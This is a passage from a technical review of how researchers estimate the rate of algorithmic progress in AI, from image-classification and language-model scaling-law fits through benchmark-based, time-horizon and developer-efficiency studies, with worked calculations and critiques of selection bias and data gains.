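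Erdil and Besiroglu's halving time differs from the one obtained by dividing their two published coefficients because they calculated it with the bootstrap, a standard way of measuring uncertainty. They drew random samples from their data, refitted the equation to each sample, calculated a halving time from each fit and took the mean. Slow refits lengthen this mean more than fast ones shorten it. For example, if one refit gives a yearly rate of 0.5 in natural logs and another gives 1.5, the halving times are 16.6 and 5.5 months, with a mean of 11.1 months, whereas the mean rate of 1.0 gives a halving time of 8.3 months.

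The bare ratio is equivalent to 0.45 orders of magnitude a year and the reported figure to 0.40. The difference is small compared with the 95% interval for the halving time, which runs from 4 to 25 months. The paper's figure of 101% for the yearly growth of effective compute is a ratio of coefficients on a natural-log scale, so it corresponds to 2.7× a year rather than a doubling.

The nine-month estimate covers only progress that saves compute. The equation also allows for better use of data, but the yearly coefficient for this is 0.019, with an interval from −0.036 to 0.089, so it can't be distinguished from zero. The dataset was small for an equation with this many unknowns, and in about 5% of the refits the data coefficients took unrealistic values unless Erdil and Besiroglu added assumptions that pulled the coefficients towards zero.

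The researchers assumed a constant rate of progress because estimating a separate rate for each year would have required data on many more AI models, especially from the early years. They warn against taking the result as evidence that the pace was constant.

### Dividing the credit with Shapley values

Compute grew while methods improved, so the rate of progress alone is not enough to determine how much of an improvement in accuracy came from better methods. The equation is also nonlinear, so the effect of each change depends on which changes came before it. Erdil and Besiroglu therefore used Shapley values, a tool from game theory that averages each change's contribution over every possible order of the changes.

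By the fitted equation, a hypothetical 2016 model trained on the same images as AlexNet with ten times the compute would be 14.4 percentage points more accurate. Counting the four years of better methods first attributes 10.4 points to them and 4.0 to the extra compute. Counting compute first attributes 5.8 points to it and 8.6 to methods. Averaging the two orders attributes 9.5 points, or 66% of the improvement, to methods and 4.9 points, or 34%, to compute.

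The paper's result for a real pair of models, AlexNet and ResNet-50, is very similar. It attributes 64.9% of the fall in error to algorithms and 35.1% to compute, with no change in the amount of data. The paper lists the total fall for this pair as 23.7 points, which is probably a misprint. Other rows of the same table show falls of 27.6 points from AlexNet to a much later model, ViT-e, and 13.8 points from ResNet-50 to ViT-e, which leaves 13.8 points for the step from AlexNet to ResNet-50.

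Across all the pairs in the study, algorithms account for between 25% and 70% of the improvement. The share is lowest among later models. Between ResNeXt-101 and BiT-L, for example, algorithms contributed 24.9%, compute 49.8% and data 25.4%. The share fell because developers increased compute and data so much between the later models. The equation assumes a constant rate of algorithmic progress, so the decline is not evidence that this progress slowed.

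### Text prediction with an augmented scaling law

Ho and colleagues applied the same approach to language models. They gathered scores for more than 400 models from about 200 papers and 25 evaluations of their own. The scores are perplexities, equal to e^L, where L is the loss, on three standard text datasets: WikiText-103 and WikiText-2, which consist of Wikipedia articles, and Penn Treebank. They had all the data required to fit the equation for 231 models, dating from 2012 to 2023.

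To the Chinchilla scaling law, with its N parameters and D training tokens, they added the idea that better methods make a model behave as if it were larger and had seen more text. After t years of progress, its effective parameters and effective data are

N_eff = N × e^(g_N × t)

D_eff = D × e^(g_D × t)

Putting these in place of N and D gives the augmented scaling law:

L = E + (A / N^α) × e^(−α_year × t) + (B / D^β) × e^(−β_year × t)

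The fit estimates α_year and β_year, the yearly falls in the two error terms. Dividing each by its scaling exponent gives the growth rates, g_N = α_year / α and g_D = β_year / β. Training compute is proportional to N × D, so the growth rate of effective compute from better methods is the sum of the two:

g_C = g_N + g_D

For example, the coefficients in the March 2024 preprint give 0.004 / 0.068 = 0.06 for parameters and 0.036 / 0.040 = 0.90 for data. The total is 0.96 natural-log points a year, so the compute needed halves every 8.7 months. The paper's own figure is 8.4 months, the median over refits to resampled data, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Halving every 8.4 months is equivalent to 0.43 OOM, or 2.7×, a year, and the interval corresponds to 1.8× to 6.3× a year.

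This result comes from one of about 90 versions of the equation. Ho and colleagues combined 15 forms of the equation with six strengths of a penalty on large coefficients. Some forms gave each benchmark its own exponents, and others allowed progress in the use of data but not of parameters. The researchers compared the versions by leaving out one model at a time, fitting each version to the rest and checking how well it predicted the missing score. The version they chose has separate constants for each benchmark but a single set of exponents and yearly rates. It predicted almost as well as the best version (a squared error of 0.0486 against 0.0485) and had two fewer unknowns.

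The total rate is more reliable than its split between parameters and data. In the example above, nearly all the progress comes from data, but neither yearly coefficient differs significantly from zero. When one is higher in a refit, the other tends to be lower, which keeps the sum fairly steady. According to Epoch AI's February 2026 review, small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes moved most of the gains from data to parameters. The apparent contrast with the image study, where nearly all the progress saved compute, therefore means little. The two equations also divide progress differently, since the image equation has a term for compute where the text equation has one for parameters.

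Ho and colleagues also used Shapley values and found a smaller role for algorithms than the image study had. Between a 2012 recurrent network and GPT-3, better algorithms account for 19% of the improvement in predicted perplexity, and growth in parameters and data accounts for 81%. Between an early Transformer from 2018 and GPT-3, better algorithms account for only 7%. Their overall range for the share due to algorithms is 5% to 40%. As with images, a low share is compatible with fast algorithmic progress, because developers were increasing physical compute even faster.

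### The revised figures and the default of 3× a year

The version that Ho and colleagues published at NeurIPS later in 2024 has different numbers. They had rechecked the data, corrected errors, and changed how they pooled results across equations. The preprint used the ten equations that predicted best, while the conference version uses a wider variety. The table gives halving times in months, with intervals in brackets, and the matching yearly factors.

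| Estimate | March 2024 preprint | Conference version |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred equation | 8.4 (4.5 to 14.3), 2.7× | 6.1 (2.4 to 14.8), 3.9× |
| Pooled across equations | 7.8 (1.5 to 17.6), 2.9× | 7.5 (0.9 to 24.6), 3.0× |

The abstract still gives a halving time of about eight months, and the usual figure of 3× a year matches the pooled estimate of 7.5 months. The revised form of the preferred equation implies nearly 4× a year. The short end of the pooled interval, a halving time of 0.9 months, is not credible because it would mean progress of about 10,000× a year. Ho and colleagues say they are themselves sceptical of the fastest values and report them for transparency.

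Epoch AI's review gives the result as 3× a year, with an interval of 1.5× to 64×. This is the conference abstract's range of 22 to 2 months converted to yearly factors, though the abstract calls it a 90% interval and the review a 95% interval. According to the review, the interval is wider than the original because it uses the updated data, and a bug that an outside researcher found in the study's code did not change the numbers much. Analyses of whether automated AI research would set off runaway progress have continued to use the 3× figure.

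The conference version also reports what happens to the preferred equation under other reasonable choices:

| Change | Halving time (months) | Yearly factor |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 6.1 | 3.9× |
| Only models trained on a benchmark's own training text | 5.7 | 4.3× |
| A term for the size of the vocabulary | 5.5 | 4.5× |
| An irreducible loss | 5.4 | 4.7× |
| Allowance for similar results within one paper | 4.5 | 6.3× |
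| Repeated passes over the data count, with diminishing value | 3.4 | 11.5× |
| Repeated passes over the data count in full | 3.0 | 16× |

All of these are faster than 3× a year. The last two rows are the least reliable, because many papers do not report the number of passes and the researchers had to drop around 100 models. When they kept those models and assumed one pass for each, the version with diminishing value gave 5.8 months, close to the original result. The intervals of all the variants overlap, so the table does not establish a faster rate, but the usual default is at the slow end of the study's checks.

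Ho and colleagues found slower progress with a simpler check, in which they picked out models that performed about as well as a given older one and measured how fast their training compute fell. The compute needed to match Megatron-LM, a large model from 2019, halved every 11.7 months (2.0× a year), and the compute needed to match ALiBi halved every 16.6 months (1.7× a year). They did not rely on this method because each estimate was based on a handful of models and the same method had given a halving time of 5.9 months for GPT-2 in the preprint.

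### One quality level for every laboratory

In the augmented scaling law, the quality of a model's methods depends only on its date. This means that all laboratories have equally good algorithms at any given time, which is plainly false. The differences would do little harm if they were random. They bias the result if laboratories with better methods also tend to choose larger or smaller training runs, as Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, argued. (Whitfill is also the researcher who found the bug.)

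His argument is easiest to follow with the data term alone. Let u stand for how much better a laboratory uses its data than the average for that year. The loss then follows

ln L = ln B − β × (ln D + u) − β_year × t

but the researchers cannot observe u, so they fit the equation without it. If laboratories with the largest datasets also have the best methods, the fit credits some of the effect of the methods to the data. The estimate of β comes out too high, and the rate of progress, β_year / β, too low. The opposite can happen if a laboratory with better methods sees less need for a huge dataset. It may be able to release the leading model with a modest amount of data, while a weaker rival uses far more and still does worse. Data then looks less useful than it is, β comes out too low, and the rate of progress is too high.

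Whitfill used a simulation to test the size of the effect. He kept the study's real dataset sizes and dates but generated artificial losses with a known rate of progress of 45% a year. The method's estimate was 16.5% a year when the correlation between u and dataset size was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. He cautions that these figures depend on how much he assumed laboratories differ.

He compares exponents as evidence of the direction of the bias. In experiments that keep the algorithm fixed and vary only scale, β is about 0.37, whereas Ho and colleagues estimated about 0.04. If the experimental value is right and β_year stays the same, the study overstates the rate of progress by a factor of about nine. That factor applies to the logarithm of the annual rate, so 3× a year would become about 1.13×. This is below the 1.5× to 64× interval, which reflects uncertainty in the data and the choice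 of equation but not this kind of bias.

The factor of nine is a rough first estimate, as Whitfill says, and the two exponents could differ for other reasons. Ho and colleagues point to the range of their data, in which about 80% of the models with known compute used between 4 × 10^17 and 10^22 FLOP. Over that range, scaling laws with small and large exponents have similar slopes.

Another possible reason is that the experimental exponent describes only the reducible part of the loss, whereas the preferred equation sets the irreducible loss E to zero and so describes the whole loss. The whole loss falls by a smaller percentage than its reducible part, which makes β smaller. It also makes β_year smaller in about the same proportion, so the rate of progress, which depends on their ratio, would barely change. Ho and colleagues give this explanation little weight because their exponents stayed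 about the same when they added an irreducible loss. But this test was weak, since the fitted irreducible loss for WikiText-103 was zero.

The size and even the direction of the bias therefore remain uncertain. Anson Ho, one of the study's lead authors, concedes in Epoch AI's review that the criticism is "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". Whitfill suggests settling the question with experiments that randomly assign compute or algorithms, or with data on an outside event that changed how much compute laboratories used without changing their methods.

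Even if all laboratories were equally good, the effects of scale and time would be hard to separate, because training runs grew while methods improved. A fit that attributes more of the improvement to scale and less to time can match the data almost as well as one that does the reverse.

### A fixed scaling slope

The preferred equation uses the same scaling exponents for every design and every year, so it cannot represent a method whose advantage grows with compute. Ho and colleagues also tried three equations with different kinds of scaling exponent, including exponents that change over time. These predicted the left-out results nearly as well as the preferred equation, explaining 88% to 91% of the variation. We therefore cannot tell from the published scores whether new methods shifted the scaling curve or made it steeper.

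Their estimate for the Transformer shows how this assumption limits the model. They added a factor to the equation that lowers every Transformer's loss by the same percentage, which they estimated at 5.4%. That reduction is equivalent to using 8.4 times the compute at 10^22 FLOP and 9.6 times at 10^25 FLOP, so the gain barely changes over a thousandfold increase in scale. Extrapolating from the LSTM experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* puts the Transformer's advantage in the hundreds at around 10^22 FLOP. That extrapolation is uncertain, but the statistical model could not have produced such a result even if it were true.

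The study also cannot separate steady progress from a single large jump. When Ho and colleagues left out all Transformers and refitted the equation, the 90% interval for the halving time ran from −11.7 to 8.0 months. A negative halving time means that the compute needed was growing, so the remaining data could not establish whether it rose or fell. They also let the rate change at the start of each year from 2016 to 2020. The earlier and later rates differed markedly only for the 2017 split, and they did not consider this strong evidence of an acceleration.

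### Loss in place of useful ability

Both studies measure performance on a narrow task. For language models, the task is predicting the next token in a few collections of text. An advantage of this measure is that researchers have reported it for many years. Ho told MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL, that the approach does not measure progress on tasks such as coding and mathematics, for which developers can tune a model separately.

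Even as a measure of text prediction, perplexity depends on details that have little to do with training efficiency. By the study's main estimate, a year of algorithmic progress lowers perplexity by about 10%. In one LSTM from before GPT-2, switching from whole words to pieces of words lowered perplexity by about 30%. In another experiment, adding Wikipedia and other high-quality text to the training data of a 1.3-billion-parameter model cut its perplexity on WikiText from 8.27 to 5.59. Each of these reductions is larger than three years of progress would produce at the estimated rate. Ho and colleagues expect that most such differences add noise or appear as one-time shifts, and they doubt that evaluation methods changed enough from year to year to explain a steady 10%.

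A model that can see more of the preceding text predicts the next token better, and developers lengthened contexts throughout the period. Ho and colleagues roughly estimate that this lowered the loss each year by 10% to 60% as much as algorithmic progress did. They attribute the ability to handle long contexts largely to better algorithms, in which case its effect should count towards total algorithmic progress. But the benefit varies by task, and a long context helps a model far more with a large body of code than with a short sum. A forecaster who applies the 3× figure to coding or mathematics has to assume that progress there has kept pace with progress in predicting Wikipedia articles.

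## Estimates from the benchmark scores of recent language models

Newer studies replace the loss on Wikipedia articles with scores on benchmarks, such as tests of mathematics, science and programming. They cover models from about 2023 to 2025, and their central estimates run from under 3× to nearly 60× a year. Some increase over the older figure of 3× is expected, because benchmark scores reflect part of the gains from post-training, which the older studies left out. But researchers have also reached very different rates from the same models and scores.

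Capability scores and compute figures are both hard to get for these models, because most benchmarks go from too hard to too easy within a year or two and many developers do not publish their compute use.

### Two ways to calculate the rate

The simpler design, which Epoch AI's review calls "lines on a graph", tracks the least compute used to reach a given capability level. Researchers find the first model to reach that level, then each later model that did so with less compute than any earlier model that reached it. They fit a straight line to the logarithm of these models' compute against date and take its slope as the rate of progress.

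Suppose the first model to score 40 on some index took 10^25 FLOP to train. A second reaches that score six months later with 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and a third after a year with 10^24. The base-10 logarithms are 25.0, 24.5 and 24.0, so the compute needed falls by one OOM, or 10×, a year. A fourth model that reached 40 late in the year with 5 × 10^24 FLOP would not affect the trend line, because it set no record. The estimate depends heavily on the first model. If its developer could have reached 40 with 3 × 10^24 FLOP, the real fall over the year was only about 3×.

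The second design uses the equation that relates capability to training compute, C = k × ln F + b, in which b stands for the quality of the methods. Researchers estimate k from models that one developer built in several sizes with the same methods. They then calculate b for every model, measure how much it rises in a year and divide by k. This is the same as

ln(yearly factor) = (yearly rise in C) / k − (yearly rise in ln F)

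Suppose ten times the compute raises capability by 0.4 within one family of models. Since ln 10 is 2.303, k is 0.174. Over a year, the leading model's capability rises from 1.5 to 2.0 and its compute triples. The rate is then 0.5 / 0.174 − 1.10 = 1.77 in natural logs, or 5.9× a year. For the same year, a k of 0.20 would give 4.1× and a k of 0.12 would give 21.5×.

The first design doesn't need k, but it usually fits each line to only a handful of models. The second can measure the trend with many more models, but its result depends on a slope that researchers have to estimate from a few model families.

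### Putting 38 benchmarks on one scale

To follow capability for longer than a single benchmark lasts, Ho and colleagues, in their 2025 paper, combined many benchmarks into one scale. They adapted a method that examiners use to compare pupils who sat different tests. The predicted score of a model on a benchmark is

score = σ(α × (C − D))

where σ is the S-shaped function from the image study, C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α sets how sharply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. The fit can place two models that never took the same test on one scale, as long as enough other models link the tests.

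The equation would fit equally well if all the capabilities and difficulties increased by the same amount, or if the whole scale stretched. The researchers therefore fixed one benchmark, WinoGrande, a common-sense test, at a difficulty of 0 and an α of 1. On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has a capability of 2.65. The equation predicts scores of 83% and 93% on WinoGrande, which hardly separates them. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and an α of 4, it would predict 17% and 93%.

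The dataset has 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible pairs. Ho and colleagues left out models with scores on three benchmarks or fewer. They did not use release dates or compute to construct the capability scale, so the steady rise they found was not built into it. The capability of the best models rose by 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67.

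That trend is fairly robust. When the researchers dropped benchmarks at random and refitted the scale 100 times, 95% of the results fell between 0.43 and 0.64 units a year. They also checked whether developers had tuned their models to well-known tests, by comparing benchmarks that large developers report results on with benchmarks that they don't. Models looked 0.12 units more capable on the benchmarks that developers report, which is about a fifth of a year's progress and could be due to chance. The main uncertainty in the rate of algorithmic progress comes from the next step, which splits the rise in capability between compute and methods.

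### Estimates from 2.7× to 20× on the same scale

Ho and colleagues had enough data to estimate k for three families of models, all from Meta and with four models each. The table shows the rate that each family's k implies, with 95% intervals in brackets. The fourth column follows the most capable models of their time, and the fifth follows the models with the highest b, which got the most capability for their compute.

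| Family | k | Yearly rise in b | Most capable models | Most efficient models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 0.30 | 5× (2 to 10) | 8× (6 to 10) |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 4× (1 to 10) | 4× (3 to 6) |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 20× (7 to 50) | 30× (20 to 40) |

A low k raises the estimate in two ways. It increases the share of the rise in capability attributed to b, and it makes each unit of b equivalent to more compute.

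With the average k of 0.168, the most capable models give the paper's central estimate of 6× a year, and the most efficient models give 9×. The first figure is lower because a developer can take the lead in capability by spending heavily on compute with ordinary methods, and including such models slows the apparent rise in b. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 result because they could not explain its low k, but they saw no strong reason to exclude it. With only the two older families, the estimate from the most capable models is 4× to 5× a year.

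They also tried a regression that predicts capability from compute and release date, without separating model families. It gives 20× a year. The coefficient for the date is 0.37, so k must be about 0.12, as low as for LLaMA 3.1. Like the fits to text results, this regression has difficulty separating the effects of compute and time.

Without the date in the regression, the slope k of capability against compute across all models is 0.22. This is probably too high, because models with more compute also tend to be newer and have better methods, so the slope also includes the effect of those methods. With this k, the rate falls to 3.5× for the most efficient models and 2.7× for the most capable.

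| Source of k | Models followed | Yearly factor | OOM a year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute only, all models | Most capable | 2.7× | 0.43 | 1.1× to 6.5× |
| Compute only, all models | Most efficient | 3.5× | 0.54 | 2.6× to 4.8× |
| Three LLaMA families | Most capable | 6× | 0.77 | 1× to 50× |
| Three LLaMA families | Most efficient | 9× | 0.95 | 3× to 40× |
| None (lines on a graph) | Least compute at each level | 10× | 1.00 | 2× to 400× |
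| Compute and date together | All | 20× | 1.30 | 7× to 40× |

The ranges for the LLaMA families span the intervals of all three, those for the lines on a graph run from the lowest result to the highest, and the rest are 95% intervals.

Ho and colleagues also grouped models into bands of capability 0.3 units wide and fitted a line to each band in which at least three models had set a new record for low compute. Ten bands qualified, and the median estimate was 10× a year. The band from 1.3 to 1.6 gave 300× a year and the band from 1.4 to 1.7 gave 10×, although two-thirds of their range is the same. The researchers consider this method less reliable than their main one and put it in an appendix.

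They also measured how much capability rose among models with about the same compute. The median was 0.4 units a year. Dividing this by the average k gives the equivalent of about 11× a year, close to the median of the lines. But the results again varied widely, from 0.1 to 1.6 units a year.

Comparing two models released close together can give a badly wrong estimate of the rate of progress. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the compute. If that rate continued for a year, the compute needed would fall by a factor of 5^12, or more than 200 million. More likely, OpenAI had used compute more sparingly than xAI. Such differences affect the estimate less over longer intervals. In its review, Epoch AI compares GPT-3, from 2020, with gpt-oss-20b, from 2025, which took about the same compute and does much better on a broad test of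 knowledge. Based on how scores rise with compute in other GPT models, Epoch AI estimates a rate between 2× and 5× a year.

### The least compute at each level of an index

Aaron Scher's estimate for MIRI, nearly 60× a year, relies entirely on fitted lines. He took compute figures from Epoch AI's database and capability scores from the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests language models. The index is the average of ten benchmarks. He fitted a line for every fifth point on the index, using models from March 2023 to September 2025 whose compute figures Epoch AI rates as "confident" or "likely".

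| Index level | Record-setting models | OOM a year | Yearly factor | Scher's weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7 | 1.20 | 16× | 5 |
| 10 | 3 | 1.85 | 70× | 5 |
| 15 | 6 | 1.04 | 11× | 8 |
| 20 | 8 | 0.93 | 8.6× | 9 |
| 25 | 7 | 2.32 | 210× | 9 |
| 30 | 5 | 1.22 | 17× | 8 |
| 35 | 5 | 1.41 | 26× | 8 |
| 40 | 6 | 1.22 | 16× | 8 |
| 45 | 6 | 4.48 | 30,000× | 8 |
| 50 | 2 | 0.32 | 2.1× | 0 |
| 55 | 2 | 1.05 | 11× | 0 |
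| 60 | 2 | 0.75 | 5.7× | 0 |

Scher chose the weights by judgement and gave no weight to levels with only two record-setting models. The weighted mean is 1.76 OOM a year, or 57×. The median of the twelve slopes is 1.21 OOM a year, or 16×.

Much of the difference between the two comes from level 45. Without it, the weighted mean falls to 1.39 OOM, or about 25×, a year. The line for that level begins with Grok 3 in February 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level about a week later with far less estimated compute, but algorithms did not improve by an order of magnitude in that week. Removing Grok 3 still leaves a slope of 3.5 OOM a year, so it is not the only reason the slope is steep. The line covers less than seven months, as the later models at that level came out by September. All the lines from level 30 upwards cover less than nine months, so their yearly rates are extrapolations.

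The median is less sensitive to a single extreme level and is the better summary of these data, but it cannot correct errors that affect many levels. GPT-4, which scores 21.5, is the first model in the dataset to pass levels 5, 10, 15 and 20. Earlier models trained with less compute probably passed some of the lower levels, but they lack a compute figure or an index score. If so, the lines for those levels start too high and are therefore too steep.

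Missing compute figures for closed models cause the same problem at higher capability levels. The dataset has no reliable figure for OpenAI's o1, which would have come before Grok 3 in its capability range and may well have used less compute. If o1 were included, Grok 3 might not have set the starting point for that range. Omissions can also make progress look too slow, because a missing model could have ended a line at a lower level of compute.

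Errors in the compute figures that do exist tend to bias the slope too. The method selects the model with the least compute, so a figure that is much too low sets a record, while one that is much too high usually isn't selected. An early version of Scher's analysis gave about 200× a year because the database had wrong figures for two models. He corrected those and checked others that strongly influenced the lines. When he removed record-setting models one at a time and refitted the lines, the slopes for most levels stayed near or above 0.9 OOM a year. Level 10 was the exception, with slopes from 0.06 to 7.0 OOM a year depending on which of its three models he left out.

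A critic objected that two models known for heavy use of compute, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, were driving the result. Scher reran the analysis without them and got a weighted mean of 44× and the same median of 16×, and the critic withdrew the objection. The same critic also argued that the method is unreliable because the slopes range from about 1× to 19,000× a year when the analysis uses only the "confident" compute figures. Scher replied that he had little confidence in any exact number but that nearly all the slopes were above 3×. This is a reasonable defence of the claim that catch-up progress has been faster than 3× a year, but it gives less support to the estimate of 60×.

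He accepted some objections. Developers may tune newer models more closely to benchmarks, and test questions may leak into training data over time. Several of the ten benchmarks also test the use of software tools, which few developers trained for in 2023. These factors make older models look worse and the rate look faster.

Reasoning models raise a different problem, because they do better by generating more text before they answer. Scher used their scores at the highest effort, so compute saved in training may instead be used each time someone runs the model. He does not think this matters much for the dangers he has in mind, since running a model through one task usually costs little. But it does matter for a measure of training efficiency, as one of his checks illustrates. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B came out 7.5 months after the company's Qwen2.5-72B and outperformed it with about a tenth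 of the training compute, which is equivalent to about 40× a year. However, the newer model was running in a reasoning mode, which the older one lacked, and was more expensive to use because it produced so much more text. The two models were close in ability before post-training.

Ho and colleagues put the graph of their own lines in an appendix because they had too little data. Scher disputes this decision too. He points out that their preferred method takes k from only twelve models, fewer than the lines use. Neither side has enough data to settle the matter, and a forecaster loses little by treating the two medians, 10× and 16×, as roughly the same finding.

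### Task time horizons

A third measure of capability is the time horizon from METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, used the logarithm of this horizon as C in the second design and estimated algorithmic progress at 3.5× a year.

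They needed to know how much the horizon grows with compute when the methods stay the same. For this they compared models of different sizes in the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, and estimated that a 1% increase in compute lengthens the horizon by about 0.45%. Suppose that the horizon doubles every seven months, as METR found for 2019 to 2025, and that compute grows 4× a year. The horizon then grows by 1.19 a year in natural logs and compute by 1.39, so the rate is

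1.19 / 0.454 − 1.39 = 1.23

or 3.4× a year. The published figure, from METR's data on individual models, is 1.265, with a 95% interval of 0.667 to 3.614. That is 0.55 OOM a year, with a range from about 2× to 37×.

The horizon measures something close to useful work and captures some of the gains from post-training. The compute slope is less certain. The Qwen 2.5 horizons were inferred from benchmark scores, and the Llama 3.1 horizons come from direct measurements that were less careful than METR's usual ones. A single slope for both families fits the data well, but the gains seem to level off for the largest models. If compute helps less at the frontier than in these families, the true rate is higher than 3.5×.

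The two studies' findings about compute are closer than their headline rates, although this result appears to support the older figure of 3× a year over the faster estimates. Ho and colleagues found that a model's time horizon grows roughly as e^(3.69 × C), where C is its score on their capability scale. Dividing 0.454 by 3.69 gives a k of 0.12, which is the LLaMA 3.1 value that produced 20× a year in their analysis.

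The estimates differ in how fast capability grew. A horizon that doubles every seven months is equivalent to 0.32 capability units a year, whereas Ho and colleagues found 0.55. Using 0.55 in the horizon calculation, with everything else unchanged, would raise the rate from 3.4× to about 22× a year.

An acceleration in 2024 could explain the gap. When Ho and colleagues allowed one break in their trend, the best-fitting break was in April 2024, with a rate of 0.35 units a year before it and 0.69 after. METR's researchers had also suggested that the doubling time of the horizon shortened from seven months to four that year. The evidence for the break is not strong, since the same procedure falsely detected an acceleration in 38% of simulated histories without one. But if the acceleration is real, an average since 2019 understates the recent rate, and estimates from the last two years should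 be higher than older ones even if both are correct.

### Differences between laboratories

All these estimates compare models from different laboratories, some of which use compute much more efficiently than others. Whitfill wrote his note on selection bias about the 2024 study of text prediction, but he thinks the same problem affects almost every estimate from observational data. The problem applies most directly to the regression that gave 20× a year, which has terms for compute and date but none for the laboratory.

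His derivation, applied to compute, shows how large the error can be. Let r be the true rate of algorithmic progress and g the yearly growth of compute, both in natural logs. Let s describe how the quality of methods varies with compute among models of the same date, so that a model with ten times the compute of its contemporaries has methods 10^s times as efficient. Then

estimated rate = r − (r + g) × s / (1 + s)

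Suppose methods improve 3× a year and compute grows 5× a year. If s is −0.25, models with ten times the compute have methods only 56% as efficient, and the regression estimate of methods' improvement would be 7.4× a year. If s is +0.25, the estimate would be 1.7× a year. Neither case requires an extreme difference between laboratories.

Whitfill's rough estimate of a ninefold overstatement should not be applied to the benchmark studies, because it depends on one exponent in the 2024 study. Dividing the logarithm of the central benchmark estimate by nine would reduce that estimate from 6× a year to 1.2×. But the benchmark estimate takes k from model families in which the developer kept its methods fixed, so the regression bias cannot affect k in the same way. The trend in b could still be biased, because b can jump when a more efficient laboratory takes the lead.

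*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (the "Secret Sauce" study) tries to measure these differences instead of assuming them away. The researchers collected 809 models from October 2022 to March 2025 with scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test. They left out reasoning models, for lack of data on the compute those use when running. Their equation is

ln(y / (1 − y)) = constant + β × log₁₀(compute) + period + developer + remainder

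where y is the score, corrected for guessing. The period term is the average improvement that all developers shared. Dividing it by β converts it into orders of magnitude of compute. For the last period, July 2024 to March 2025, it is 0.692 relative to the first, October 2022 to September 2023. With a β of 0.789, the gain is 10^(0.692 / 0.789), or 7.5×.

The yearly rate depends on how much time this total is assumed to cover. The equation compares the averages of the two periods, so the appropriate span is the time between their midpoints, about 1.6 years, which gives 0.54 OOM, or 3.5×, a year. Spreading the gain over the full two and a half years of data would understate the rate, at 2.2× a year.

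Even 3.5× a year suggests a steadier pace than the data show. The middle period already has a gain of 7.8× over the first, so the estimates contain no shared progress at all between the middle period and the last. The uncertainty is large enough to allow for some. The result also changes a great deal with the choice of models, as the same conversion shows for the study's other samples:

| Sample | β | Period term | Shared gain | Yearly factor |
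|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 809 models | 0.789 | 0.692 | 7.5× | 3.5× |
| 122 models from major developers | 0.885 | 0.307 | 2.2× | 1.6× |
| The half of these with less compute | 1.096 | 0.257 | 1.7× | 1.4× |
| The half with more compute | 0.467 | 0.799 | 51× | 11× |

The estimates in the second and third rows are statistically indistinguishable from no progress. In the last row β is low, and as with k in the other studies, a low value means that a similar rise in scores implies a much larger saving of compute. The 3.5× estimate is therefore no more reliable than the others, although it is based on far more models. Many of the 809 models are variants of the same base model, so they provide less independent evidence than 809 unrelated models would.

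The study estimates that the most efficient developers need up to 61 times less compute than the group of small developers to get the same score. Microsoft's advantage over that group is 60.5× and DeepSeek's is only 2.3×, a gap of about 26×. Part of Microsoft's lead may come from training on text written by larger models, whose compute isn't counted. Models from a single developer also differ widely. After adjusting for date and compute, the study found a 41-fold difference in efficiency between the 90th and 10th percentiles. At 3.5× a year, shared progress would take about three years to make up a gap of that size.

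Such gaps can easily distort a line on a graph. In the study, the compute that major developers needed for a score of 15% fell 50-fold between Google's Flan-UL2 and Nvidia's Minitron 4B. Shared progress added 0.7 to the log-odds of the newer model's score, and the switch from Google to Nvidia added 0.8. More than half of the apparent progress therefore came from the change of developer, because Nvidia is better at making small models.

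The benchmark scores also give weak evidence about the direction of Whitfill's bias. Developers that build larger models tend to be less efficient in these data, which would make a regression on compute and date overstate progress. But the relationship is not statistically significant, and the compute figures for several of the largest closed models are rough outside estimates.

A catch-up rate should include differences in efficiency between developers, because the most efficient developer sets the minimum cost. Someone projecting effective compute at the frontier should not assume that these differences recur every year, because a laboratory can copy a rival's better methods only once and then has to wait for new ones.

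## Gains from data, distillation and post-training

A study that compares models by score and compute counts every efficiency gain as progress, whether it comes from a better architecture, cleaner training text or training on a larger model's answers. Epoch AI's review points out that progress of 10× a year would mean a millionfold gain in efficiency over the almost six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, yet the two architectures have a lot in common. If the gain was anywhere near that large, new architectures alone are unlikely to explain it.

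### The case for data

Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that forecasters should divide AI progress into compute, algorithms and data. His main example compares two families of open models, Llama 2 and the newer Qwen3. He considers their architecture and training set-up practically identical, but Qwen3 performs far better. Meta trained Llama 2 mostly on lightly filtered web pages, whereas Alibaba trained Qwen3 on large amounts of synthetic data (text that another model generated), including mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions similar to those on benchmarks. Millidge thinks that matching Qwen3's performance using Llama 2's kind of data would take many orders of magnitude more compute.

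Part of this gain depends on what people choose to measure. Millidge notes that Llama 2 probably contains more information about obscure forum posts and web spam, but no benchmark tests that.

He also points to spending on data. Scale AI and Surge AI, which supply training data written or labelled by people, each had revenue of about $1 billion, and he believes most of it came from large AI laboratories. Developers also pay for reinforcement learning environments, such as copies of shopping websites, where a model learns by attempting tasks. Epoch AI puts the data-related spending of OpenAI and Anthropic in the billions of dollars. This spending shows that developers expect better data to help, but it doesn't show how much compute better data saves.

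Millidge describes his evidence as "theoretically just vibes". Nobody has released a model trained with GPT-4's compute on GPT-3's kind of data, so the effect of better data is hard to tell apart from the effect of scale. He thinks new methods, including reinforcement learning and changes to network design, have mattered more since about 2024.

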